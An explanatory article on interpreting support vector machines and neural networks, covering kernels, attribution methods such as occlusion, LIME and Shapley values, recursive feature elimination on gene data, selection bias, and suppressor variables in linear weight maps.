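# Interpretability of neural networks and support vector machines: accuracy, explanation and which inputs matter

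## What are neural networks and kernel machines, and how can one ask which inputs matter?

Neural networks and kernel machines are two families of models that learn to predict from examples. A training procedure starts from cases with known answers, such as tissue samples of known type or e-mails that users have marked as spam, and adjusts a formula until its outputs fit those answers. The formula then predicts the answers for new cases. It takes each case as a list of inputs, which are measured quantities such as a patient's age, the activity of a gene or the brightness of a pixel. The best-known kernel machine is the support vector machine (SVM), which sorts cases into two classes. Neural networks underlie most present-day AI, from image recognition to chatbots.

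Interpretability is the study of how such models arrive at their predictions, and much of it concerns which inputs a prediction depends on. Some models have a formula short enough to read. The survey *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2021) counts SVMs and networks with several layers among the "opaque" models. These often predict better than readable ones, though by how much is disputed, and they need a separate method, applied after training, to explain them.

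### From a linear score to a support vector machine

Both families build on the linear score:

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, one for each input, and b is a constant offset. A positive score means one class (+1) and a negative score means the other (−1). The points where the score is zero form the boundary between the classes. This boundary is a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and a "hyperplane" in general.

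If one such boundary separates the training examples, infinitely many do. An SVM is the linear score whose boundary has the widest margin, the empty strip between the two classes. Each training example xᵢ has a class yᵢ, either +1 or −1. If w and b are scaled so that the examples nearest the boundary score exactly +1 or −1, the strip has width 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Training therefore makes w as short as possible while keeping yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example. Real data seldom separate this cleanly. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) introduced the soft margin, which lets some examples fall inside the strip or on the wrong side of it, with a penalty that the user sets.

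The solution has a convenient form. The best w is always a weighted sum of training examples, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, and the weight αᵢ is zero for every example that lies safely outside the strip. The examples that keep a non-zero weight are the support vectors. One could delete all the others, train again and get the same boundary. For data that separate without error, Cortes and Vapnik also give a bound on mistakes: the expected error rate on new cases is no higher than the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. On real problems they found ratios as low as 0.03. Putting the sum for w back into the score gives

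f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b

so a new case x now enters only through its inner products with the support vectors.

A linear score fails on some very simple patterns. Suppose there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the class is +1 when exactly one of them is 1. The score would have to be positive at (1,0) and (0,1) and negative at (0,0) and (1,1). But the scores in each pair add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which can't be both positive and negative, so no choice of weights works. A linear score can succeed if it is given extra quantities, here x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The score x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂² − ½, which equals (x₁ − x₂)² − ½, is linear in these quantities and gets all four cases right. The space of such quantities is called the feature space, and a flat boundary there can be curved in terms of the original inputs.

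Feature spaces get large quickly. Cortes and Vapnik mention that polynomials of degree 4 or 5 in 200 inputs may call for a billion dimensions. A kernel avoids the labour of computing them. It is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two examples are and that equals their inner product in some feature space. For two inputs, (x·x′)² works out to x₁²x₁′² + 2x₁x₂x₁′x₂′ + x₂²x₂′², which is the inner product of (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) with the same three quantities for x′. Squaring one number thus replaces the construction of the features. Putting a kernel in place of the plain inner product gives the general SVM:

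f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b

A kernel machine is any model that computes a weighted sum of similarities to training examples. Such a sum is enough even when the feature space has infinitely many dimensions. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008) explain this with the representer theorem in their review, *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*. According to the theorem, for a large class of training objectives that combine the error on the training examples with a penalty on complicated functions, the best function is always a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training examples.

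The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), where ‖x − x′‖² is the squared distance between the two examples. Identical examples have similarity 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster when the parameter γ is larger. For two examples at distance 1, the similarity is 0.90 if γ = 0.1, 0.37 if γ = 1, and about 0.00005 if γ = 10. When γ is small, every support vector affects the score over a wide region and the boundary is smooth. As γ grows, each support vector affects a smaller region, and the boundary can bend around single examples, including mislabelled ones.

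### From a linear score to a neural network

A neural network is made of units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a linear score and then sets negative results to zero: h = max(0, w·x + b). This operation is called ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". The units in a layer all receive the same inputs, but each has its own weights. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer is usually a plain linear score. The network needs the ReLU or another nonlinear function between layers because a linear score of linear scores is still a linear score.

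Two units are enough to produce the pattern that the linear score could not. Let h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and let the output be h₁ + h₂ − ½. At (1,0) the first unit gives 1 and the output is +½. At (0,1) the second unit gives 1 and the output is again +½. At (0,0) and (1,1) both units give 0 and the output is −½.

In practice, these weights come from gradient descent. Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the known answers. Back-propagation calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the loss. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. Standard methods find the one optimal decision function for an SVM's training problem, but gradient descent on a network is not guaranteed to find an optimum, and two runs from different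 random starts usually end with different weights.

Even small networks have many weights. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) trained one to drive a simulated car out of a valley. It has two inputs (the car's position and velocity), hidden layers of 24 and 48 ReLU units, and three outputs, one for each possible action. That makes 72 + 1,200 + 147 = 1,419 adjustable numbers.

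For explanation, the most important difference between the two families is where their features come from. The SVM had the product x₁x₂ before training began, because someone had picked a kernel that contains it, whereas the network learned h₁ and h₂ during training. Cortes and Vapnik describe their mapping into feature space as "chosen a priori", and they compare it with the neural networks that Frank Rosenblatt studied in 1962. Rosenblatt had no method for training all the weights, so he fixed the hidden units and adjusted only the output weights. Back-propagation made it possible to train all the weights in 1986. SVMs return to Rosenblatt's scheme of fixed features, but with a far larger fixed layer and a principled way to choose the output weights.

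Users of SVMs try several values of γ and keep the one that predicts best, but this tunes one number and leaves the kind of similarity unchanged. (Kernels that adapt to the data exist, but they are not the normal practice.) Hofmann and colleagues give an example of what a fixed kernel can miss. If the pixels of every image are scrambled in the same way, the Gaussian kernel gives exactly the same similarities. It does not use the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together unless the designer builds that in. A network's units can come to respond to a group of neighbouring pixels during training, but because nobody chose those units, nobody knows beforehand what they compute.

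### Explaining by inputs and explaining by examples

A doctor who wants to know why a model puts a patient at high risk can get two quite different kinds of answer. One is a list of the inputs that mattered, such as blood pressure and, to a lesser degree, age. The other is a list of earlier patients whom this one resembles.

A nonlinear SVM gives the list of patients directly. Its score is a sum with one term for each support vector, so a score of +0.8 might break down into +0.6 from patient 17, +0.5 from patient 203 and −0.3 from patient 88. Dahlin and colleagues call kernel machines interpretable for this reason, and they trained some to imitate their car-driving network. But the sum does not show which inputs made patient 17 similar, because the Gaussian kernel merges the differences in age, blood pressure and all other inputs into a single distance. Belle and Papantonis name this as the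 general weakness of explanation by example. They add that people must be able to make sense of the examples, which is easy with photographs but hard with lists of several hundred numbers. The sum can also be very long. Hofmann and colleagues worry that long sums are slow to compute, and a doctor would also struggle to look through 3,000 support vectors.

Only the linear SVM gives both kinds of answer. Its sum over examples reduces to w, which has one weight for each input, though those weights don't necessarily measure importance. With a Gaussian kernel, w has infinitely many components, and none of them corresponds to a single input. In a neural network, the weights beyond the first layer connect units to other units, and the network keeps no list of training examples. Finding the important inputs therefore takes extra work for both nonlinear models.

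Asking which inputs matter also requires choosing a scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. The two can differ without either being wrong. For example, if f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂, changing x₂ has no effect when x₁ is 0, but raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 2 to f when x₁ is 1. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that inputs which matter globally may not matter for a given case, and vice versa.

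"Global" has more than one meaning. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes how much an input contributes to the variation in a model's predictions from how much it contributes to their accuracy. If a model has fitted noise in an input, its predictions will vary with that input without being more accurate, so the input would rank high on the first measure and low on the second.

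### Methods that only query the model

One can study which inputs matter without looking inside the model, by changing the inputs and recording what happens to the output. This works equally well on an SVM and on a neural network. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) brings together 26 explanation methods that work this way, all by simulating the removal of inputs.

Explanation methods have to simulate removing an input, because a trained model needs a value for every input. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three kinds of replacement. The missing input can be given a fixed baseline value, such as zero, the average, or grey for a pixel; a value drawn at random from the data, regardless of the other inputs; or a value drawn only from cases that match the remaining inputs. Random draws can produce impossible cases, such as a height of 190 cm with a weight of 12 kg, and nobody knows what a model's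 output means for such cases. Matched draws avoid this but spread credit among correlated inputs. In one experiment, Fumagalli and colleagues used a formula that depended on only three of four inputs. When the correlation between the inputs was 0.9 and the replacements were matched draws, the unused input on its own seemed to have as large an effect as the other three.

Occlusion, the simplest method of this kind, replaces one input with its baseline value, leaves the rest unchanged, and records how much the prediction drops. Testing all d inputs takes d + 1 queries. With images, one usually covers a whole patch at a time, since a single pixel rarely matters.

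Permutation importance is similar to occlusion, but it measures how much an input matters across a whole set of cases. The method shuffles one input among cases with known answers, so that each patient gets some other patient's age, for example, and measures how much worse the model then predicts. The statistician Leo Breiman proposed it in 2001 for random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, but it works with any type of model.

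Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), approximates a model near one case with a linear model that people can read. It first divides the case into recognisable pieces, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes many copies with random pieces switched off and runs the original model on each. Finally, it fits a linear model to the results, which counts copies closer to the original more heavily and may use only a limited number of pieces. The weights of the linear model are the explanation. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining each prediction from Google's Inception network for images took around ten minutes.

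In one example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained an SVM with a Gaussian kernel to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME then showed that its prediction for one post rested on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. In the training data, "Posting" occurred in 22% of the posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The test score hadn't revealed the problem, presumably because the test posts had the same headers. The example is a strong argument for asking which inputs matter, though it took the word count as well as LIME to confirm the problem.

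LIME's inventors acknowledge two limits. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input being explained, no linear approximation will be faithful to it, although one can measure how bad the fit is. Dividing an image into patches and switching them on and off can also never show that a model classifies photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tint.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of cooperation. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are present. Start with no inputs and add them one at a time. Each arrival changes the output by some amount, and the amount can depend on which inputs came earlier. The Shapley value of an input is its average effect over all possible orders:

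φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The effects along any one order add up to the prediction minus the output with no inputs, so the Shapley values do too.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made the Shapley value popular in machine learning under the name SHAP. They consider explanations that give each input a number and add the numbers up, and they require three properties: the sum must equal the prediction, an absent input must get zero, and an input's number must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Only the Shapley values satisfy all three. They also show that LIME's regression would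 return the Shapley values if it weighted the altered copies in a particular way instead of by its usual rule of thumb.

The Shapley formula is slow to calculate exactly because it needs the model's output for every subset of the inputs, and d inputs have 2ᵈ subsets: 1,024 for ten inputs, over a million for twenty and over a billion for thirty. In a timing test in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025), direct calculation handled at most 20 inputs in 20 seconds. Most software therefore uses only a sample of the subsets, which introduces some error.

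The Gaussian kernel is a product with one factor for each input. Mohammadi and colleagues use this to compute all the Shapley values of a Gaussian-kernel SVM exactly, in time that grows only with the square of the number of inputs, and they ran the method with 1,000 inputs. The method "removes" an input by setting its factor to 1, as though the new case matched every support vector perfectly on that input. The values are exact under this definition, but they may differ from Shapley values that use a baseline.

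### A formula with two inputs

These methods disagree even on a function as simple as f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂, so the difficulty of probing complicated models is not the only reason they disagree. The prediction is 3 for the case (1,1) and 0 for the baseline (0,0). The two remaining combinations give f(1,0) = 1 and f(0,1) = 0.

Occlusion sets x₁ to 0, and the prediction falls from 3 to 0, so x₁ gets a score of 3. Setting only x₂ to 0 lowers the prediction to 1, so x₂ gets 2. Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. If x₁ comes first, it adds 1 and x₂ then adds 2. If x₂ comes first, it adds 0 and x₁ then adds 3. The averages are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Gradient times input, a common method for networks, multiplies the slope of the prediction in each input by the input's value. The slopes at (1,1) are 1 + 2x₂ = 3 and 2x₁ = 2, so the scores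 are 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding each input alone to the baseline | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The formula is known, and none of the methods has made an error. Every method credits x₁ with 1 for the term x₁, which involves no other input. The interaction term 2x₁x₂ adds 2 to the prediction only when both inputs are present, and the formula does not determine how to divide that 2 between them. Adding each input alone credits it to neither. The Shapley value splits it equally, and occlusion counts it in full for both inputs, so its scores add up to 5 although the prediction is 3. Gradient times input agrees with occlusion here because the formula is linear in each input taken separately. For x₁² at x₁ = 1, gradient times input would give 2 and occlusion would give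 1.

LIME can give any answer between these. A linear model fitted to the four on/off combinations with equal weights has slopes of 2 and 1, the same as the Shapley values. If each switched-off input divides a combination's weight by three, the slopes become 2.5 and 1.5. As the weights concentrate around (1,1), the slopes approach 3 and 2. So how much of the interaction is credited to each input depends on the width of the neighbourhood, which the user chooses.

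Permutation importance is a global measure and needs a set of cases. Suppose both inputs are independently 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the formula predicts the target perfectly. Shuffling x₁ then raises the average squared error from 0 to 2.5, and shuffling x₂ raises it to 1. Like occlusion, permutation importance leaves the other input in place, so it attributes the whole interaction to each input, as Fumagalli and colleagues show in general.

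The baseline matters at least as much as the method. If the normal value of x₁ is 1, the baseline becomes (1,0), and occlusion and the Shapley value both give 0 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. This reverses the ranking, even though the formula and the case are the same.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, prove that the pattern is general. They rewrite fourteen methods for explaining networks as weighted sums of the inputs' separate effects and their interactions, and the methods differ mainly in the weights. In their example, a photograph's score as a study room is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each word equals 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 otherwise. When all three objects are present, the Shapley value gives the book 3⅔ and occlusion gives it 5. Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful method must divide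 each interaction exactly once among the inputs that take part in it, which Shapley values do and occlusion does not.

That seems right for someone who wants to divide up a prediction, but less so for someone who wants to know the effect of removing the lamp. Removing it would lower the score by the full 2, which is the value occlusion gives.

In real models, the choice of measure can change the sign of an input's importance as well as its size. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a language model trained to rate film reviews the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" lowers the rating when it is added alone. However, its Shapley value is positive, and adding it to all the other words raises the rating, because after "bad" it signals that a more favourable judgement will follow. A reader who saw only one of these numbers would misunderstand what "but" does in that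 model.

Researchers often compare rankings with a removal test, also known as pixel flipping, in which they delete inputs in order of claimed importance and record how fast the prediction changes. A faster change counts as evidence for a better ranking, provided that the model's output is still meaningful with half the inputs removed. On the two-input formula with baseline (0,0), the test cannot distinguish between the methods in the table. They all rank x₁ first, so the prediction drops from 3 to 0 at the first deletion and stays there.

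## Can the weights of a linear support vector machine be read as importance?

The attribution methods gave different results for x₁ + 2x₁x₂ because its two inputs interact. Inputs don't interact in a linear SVM's score, so moving one from its baseline to its actual value changes the score by its weight times the difference, whatever the other inputs are. Occlusion and the Shapley value both equal this change, and so does gradient times input if the baseline is zero. The weights also seem to rank the inputs globally, with a larger absolute weight meaning a more important input.

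However, weights depend on units. A model that gives height a weight of 0.02 in centimetres gives it a weight of 2 in metres. Users therefore usually standardise the inputs by subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that each weight is the effect of a change of one standard deviation. Standardising changes the trained model as well as the ranking, because training an SVM penalises large weights, and an input with a narrow numerical range needs a large weight to have much effect.

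Guyon, Weston and colleagues (2002) argued in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines* that the inputs with the largest weights influence the decision most, so if the classifier performs well, those inputs are the most informative. Later work disputed both the condition that the classifier performs well and the inference that the most influential inputs are the most informative.

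### Recursive feature elimination

Guyon and colleagues worked with DNA microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, usually in only a few dozen patients. They wanted a short list of genes that could serve as a diagnostic test. Their method, recursive feature elimination (RFE), repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear SVM on the inputs that remain.
2. Square each weight.
3. Remove the input with the smallest squared weight.

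The input that survives longest ranks first. RFE squares the weights because SVM training minimises ½(w₁² + w₂² + …), and removing input i changes this quantity by about ½wᵢ². RFE therefore drops the input whose removal changes the training objective least. To save time, it can drop half of the inputs in each round until a few hundred are left.

Retraining matters because similar inputs share weight. Guyon and colleagues imagine five inputs that record two equally useful measurements, A twice and B three times. A single SVM might give each copy of A a weight of 1/4 and each copy of B a weight of 1/6. Someone who kept the top two inputs would have A twice and no B. RFE removes one copy of B and retrains, and the weights of the two remaining copies rise to 1/4. The last two inputs left are one A and one B. So a highly informative input can have a low weight because it is redundant. The order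 among copies is arbitrary, and in real data a slight change in the set of inputs often gave a completely different RFE ranking.

Guyon and colleagues compared RFE with an earlier method that ranks each gene separately, by the difference between its means in the two classes divided by the sum of its standard deviations. One data set covered 7,129 genes in patients with two types of leukaemia, with 38 patients for training and 34 for testing. An SVM using 8 or 16 genes chosen by RFE classified all 34 test patients correctly. With the single-gene ranking, the best result was one error, using 64 genes. An SVM using all 7,129 genes made five errors. With the same genes, changing the type of classifier made little difference.

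The most striking results came from leave-one-out testing, which trains on all patients but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each patient. Two genes were enough to classify all 72 leukaemia patients correctly. On 62 colon samples (40 tumours and 22 normal tissues, with 2,000 genes), four genes gave 98% accuracy, compared with 86% for the single-gene ranking.

The RFE ranking also looked better biologically. The normal colon samples contained more muscle than the tumours, so a muscle gene can separate the classes without being related to cancer. The first smooth-muscle gene ranked 5th in the single-gene ranking but only 41st in RFE. A literature search found a plausible link to colon cancer for each of the top seven RFE genes, but this is weak evidence because one of the seven was labelled as a gene of the parasite *Trypanosoma*.

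### Selection bias

Guyon and colleagues chose the two leukaemia genes and the four colon genes using data from all the patients, and only then tested by leaving out one patient at a time. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) pointed out in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* that each left-out patient's data had already influenced the choice of genes. Avoiding this bias requires repeating the whole selection for each test, without the test patients.

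Ambroise and McLachlan showed how large the effect can be by running RFE on 20 versions of the colon data with shuffled labels, which left nothing to learn. With 128 selected genes, the average leave-one-out error was still close to zero. When they repeated the gene selection inside the test, the estimated error was 40 to 45%, about what guessing would give.

They then split the real colon data at random into 31 training and 31 test samples, 50 times. The average test error was lowest with 26 genes, at 17.5%. They estimated that, with all 62 colon samples available for training, the uncorrected method understated the error by 10 to 15 percentage points. On the leukaemia data, where the classes are easier to separate, they estimated that it understated the error by 2 to 3 points.

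Guyon and colleagues had also encountered overfitting. Starting from an RFE selection, they searched through combinations of genes and easily found a pair with zero leave-one-out error and a very wide margin. On the 34 leukaemia test patients, this pair made 13 errors, while always predicting the more common type would have made 14. They suspected that RFE has some built-in protection against such overfitting, but the results with shuffled labels suggest that the protection is limited.

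Even after the correction, the genes RFE selects carry information, since the 17.5% error is half the 35% one would get by calling every colon sample a tumour. Discarding most of the genes did little harm to prediction, though it did not improve it. The error stayed about level until around 64 genes were left, then rose sharply. But treating the surviving genes as *the* important ones is a problem. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that repeating the selection on part of the data will generally give a list that shares at most a few genes with the original.

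The SVM may have ranked the muscle genes low partly because some samples were mislabelled. Guyon and colleagues attribute the low ranking to the support vectors, the borderline cases, which included tumours with a lot of muscle and normal samples with little. They add that the method therefore depends on clean data. Ambroise and McLachlan list six colon samples whose labels are in doubt. The two papers appear to number the samples the same way, and if they do, four of the seven support vectors in Guyon and colleagues' seven-gene model are among those six.

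### Weights that cancel noise

Guyon and colleagues argue that if a classifier performs well, the inputs with the largest weights are the most informative. Correct testing can establish whether the classifier performs well, but the conclusion about its weights can be wrong even for the best possible classifier, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Neuroscientists often train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart from brain recordings, then draw a map of its weights. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place.

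Their simplest example has two sensors. One picks up the signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and the other only the disturbance. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal perfectly. The weights are 1 and −1, equal in size, although the second sensor picks up none of the signal.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse a less extreme version in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Input 1 is the class (+1 or −1, equally often) plus noise with a variance of 0.8. Input 2 is only noise, with a variance of 0.5. Suppose that the two noises have a correlation of 0.8. Their covariance is then 0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.506, so when input 2 is higher by 1, the noise in input 1 is higher by 0.506/0.5 = 1.01 on average. The best linear classifier subtracts this predictable part:

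score = x₁ − 1.01x₂

When w is scaled to length 1, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. Input 2, which is uninformative on its own, has the slightly larger weight in absolute value. Using it lowers the error rate from 13% with input 1 alone to 3% with both inputs. A linear SVM with plenty of training data would learn nearly the same weights.

An input like this is called a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the target by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another input. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model has to correct for age, so it gives age a nonzero weight.

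Standardising helps with part of the problem. Input 1 has a total variance of 1.8 (1 from the class and 0.8 from the noise), so its standard deviation is 1.34, while that of input 2 is 0.71. On a common scale the weights become 0.94 and −0.50, and input 1 ranks first. But input 2 still looks more than half as important as input 1, and adding an exact copy of input 1 to the data reverses the order. An SVM will split the weight equally between the copies, 0.47 each, so the uninformative input will rank first again.

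RFE would remove one copy of input 1 and then keep inputs 1 and 2 as the best pair. For prediction, that is the correct choice. It would be a mistake only to conclude that input 2 differs between the classes, which is the kind of conclusion a biologist would like to draw from a list of genes. Forcing most weights to zero does not solve this either, because a suppressor that improves predictions can survive the pruning. (Many other attribution methods also credit suppressors, as Wilming and colleagues show.)

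### Activation patterns

In their 2013 paper, Haufe and colleagues also proposed a correction. It multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs:

a = Σw

The result is called the activation pattern. (The full formula also divides by the variance of the score, which does not affect the ranking.) In the two-input case, Σ has the variances 1.8 and 0.5 on its diagonal and the covariance 0.506 off it, so

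a₁ = 1.8 × 0.70 − 0.506 × 0.71 = 0.91

a₂ = 0.506 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.71 = 0

up to rounding. The suppressor drops out.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Weight after standardising | 0.94 | −0.50 |
| Activation pattern | 0.91 | 0 |

Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one input and the model's score. The noise in input 2 does not covary with the score, because the classifier has removed from the score everything that input 2 could predict.

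Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on simulated recordings from 64 sensors, with a weak signal, a strong disturbance that partly overlapped it, and random noise. They trained logistic regression, another linear classifier, on 100 such data sets. The correlation between the weights and the true location of the signal was 0.44 without a penalty on large weights, and 0.65 or 0.76 with one, depending on the type of penalty. For the patterns it was 0.96 to 0.99. The weights were consistently large in a corner where there was only disturbance, so repeating the experiment would not have exposed the error. The patterns' high correlation is less surprising, because the simulated data were generated the way the correction assumes.

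The correction treats each input as a multiple of the model's score plus a remainder uncorrelated with the score, a split that is always possible for a linear model. It also makes the stronger assumption that the score captures the signal of interest. If the classifier is poor, some noise remains in its score, and inputs that contain only this noise will appear in the pattern. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking accuracy on new data before interpreting a pattern. The pattern also can't separate two brain processes that occur together, or a cancer gene from a muscle gene if both differ between tumours and normal tissue.

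For classifiers fitted by least squares, Haufe and colleagues prove that the activation pattern is proportional to the covariance of each input with the target, taken one input at a time. With two classes, this amounts to the difference between the class means. The result does not hold exactly for an SVM, but it shows what kind of information the activation pattern gives. Guyon and colleagues had moved from single-gene rankings to SVM weights because the weights reflect how genes work together, and using the activation pattern largely means judging each gene separately again.

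As a result, the pattern describes the data more than the model. If the data contained a copy of input 1 with a weight of zero, changing the copy would not affect the score, but its pattern value would still be 0.91. Someone looking for brain regions involved in a task may well want to find that copy, but an engineer who wants to know which sensors the model needs would not.

### Do brain maps go wrong in practice?

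The examples show that weights can mislead, but not how often they do. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) took up this question in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objecting that the examples of Haufe and colleagues were specific cases with a weak signal. They took real recordings from electrodes placed inside a resting patient's skull (electrocorticography), divided them into trials of two imaginary conditions, and added an artificial signal to one condition. They varied the signal's strength and the number of channels that received it, from 2 to all 38. Then they trained a linear SVM, and a variant that groups inputs by channel, and checked whether channels without the added signal ranked high.

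Such false positives occurred only when the signal was weak compared with the noise, and they rarely reached the top ten. The cosine similarity between the SVM's weights and the true signal, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.66 for single time points and 0.84 for whole channels. Testing each channel separately, which is often treated as the safe alternative, also produced false positives, but when the signal was strong.

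Signal strength also matters in the two-input example. If the noise in input 1 had a variance of 0.08 instead of 0.8, there would be less to cancel, and the weight of input 2 would fall from about the same size as input 1's weight to a third of that size.

These simulations offer only limited reassurance. All the noise came from one patient, and Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda did not vary the correlation between channels, which creates suppressors. False positives were least likely to rank high when the signal was spread over many channels, but in real recordings typically only 2 to 20% of channels respond to a given condition. They also acknowledge that it is hard to know which of their simulated cases a real data set resembles. The simulations support trusting a weight map when the signal is known to be strong, but the signal's strength is usually part of what the researcher wants to find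 out.

Researchers still publish weight maps, sometimes with a second analysis as a check. Kromm, Branco and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal location for gesture decoding in the sensorimotor cortex*, scanned ten people making 20 hand gestures to find where to place electrodes for a brain-computer interface. They trained a linear SVM for each of the 190 pairs of gestures and averaged the absolute weights at each point of the brain. They also trained a separate SVM on the small neighbourhood around each point and mapped its accuracy. Both maps peaked in the hand region, where the local accuracy reached 19 to 32%, compared with 5% for guessing. The suppressor problem affects the accuracy map much less, because a neighbourhood that contains only noise can't predict the gesture. The accuracy map is therefore better evidence, and the weight map is more credible because it agrees with it.

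### What a weight does tell

A weight is exactly how much the score changes when that input alone rises by one unit. In the two-input example, raising input 2 by 1 while holding input 1 fixed lowers the score by 0.71. This holds for every case, and larger or smaller changes in the input change the score in proportion. For a nonlinear SVM, the effect depends on the inputs' starting values.

In the data, however, the inputs seldom change alone. When input 2 is higher by 1, input 1 is higher by 1.01 on average, which adds 0.71 to the score and cancels the effect of input 2. This is why the activation pattern is zero for input 2 even though its weight is not. The weight predicts how the model's score will change if someone edits only that entry in a patient's record. It does not predict how scores will vary between patients who differ in that entry, let alone what would happen to a patient's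 health if a treatment changed it.

The difference matters when people inspect a model for bias. Haufe and colleagues (2026) discuss a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model might be using sex to predict work performance, or it might be removing the influence of sex from another input, such as a test score that differs between men and women for reasons unrelated to the job. The weight could be the same in both cases, so people can only tell them apart by studying how the inputs relate to each other and to performance.

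## How are the important inputs of a nonlinear support vector machine found?

In a nonlinear SVM, unlike a linear one, an input can count towards a class in one case and against it in another. In *Visualization of Nonlinear Classification Models in Neuroimaging*, Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues scanned the brains of six people watching a screen that was either blank or showed a flickering checkerboard on its left half, its right half or both halves. In one analysis, the "left" and "right" scans formed one class, and the "blank" and "both" scans formed the other. When the area for the right half of the screen is quiet, more activity in the area for the left half suggests "left". When the right-half area is also active, it suggests "both", which is in the other class. A single weight for the left-half area would therefore have to be both positive and negative.

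Since the weights in feature space do not belong to single inputs either, methods for finding the important inputs start from the score itself.

### Slopes and sensitivity maps

The simplest approach is to calculate how steeply the score changes with each input at the case in question. For a Gaussian kernel, the slope in input j is

∂f/∂xⱼ = −2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ (xⱼ − xᵢⱼ) k(xᵢ, x)

where xᵢⱼ is the value of input j in support vector i. The score rises as x moves towards a positive support vector and falls as x moves towards a negative one. The size of each effect depends on the remaining gap in input j and on the similarity. Johnson, Laparra and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Methods and their derivatives*, list such formulas for the common kernels. Once the SVM is trained, its slopes need only a sum over the support vectors, much like a prediction.

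These slopes describe one case. To get a global ranking, one can square them and average over many cases:

sⱼ = average of (∂f/∂xⱼ)²

The result is called a sensitivity map because each input in a brain scan is a location. Researchers first used the idea on neural networks. Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2011) applied it to SVMs and two other kinds of kernel model trained on brain scans in *Visualization of nonlinear kernel models in neuroimaging by sensitivity maps*. For a linear SVM, sⱼ is wⱼ², the quantity that recursive feature elimination uses to rank inputs.

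Squaring the slopes keeps positive and negative values from cancelling when they are averaged. A conference poster with the same title, by Rasmussen, Madsen and colleagues (2010), describes a simulated brain with four active regions, A to D, each at +1 or −1. The class equals A × C, while B and D are unrelated to it. No region is informative alone, and a linear SVM classified 50% of the noisy images correctly, the same as guessing, while a nonlinear SVM classified 90% correctly. If the nonlinear SVM's score were exactly A × C, its slope with respect to A would be C, which is +1 in half of the cases and −1 in the other half. The average slope would be 0, as it is for the irrelevant regions B and D, but the average squared slope would be 1.

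However, squaring the slopes discards the direction of the effect. In their checkerboard study, Rasmussen, Schmah and colleagues keep the direction by grouping cases with similar inputs and similar slopes, then averaging the unsquared slopes within each group. This produces several maps, each valid for one kind of case.

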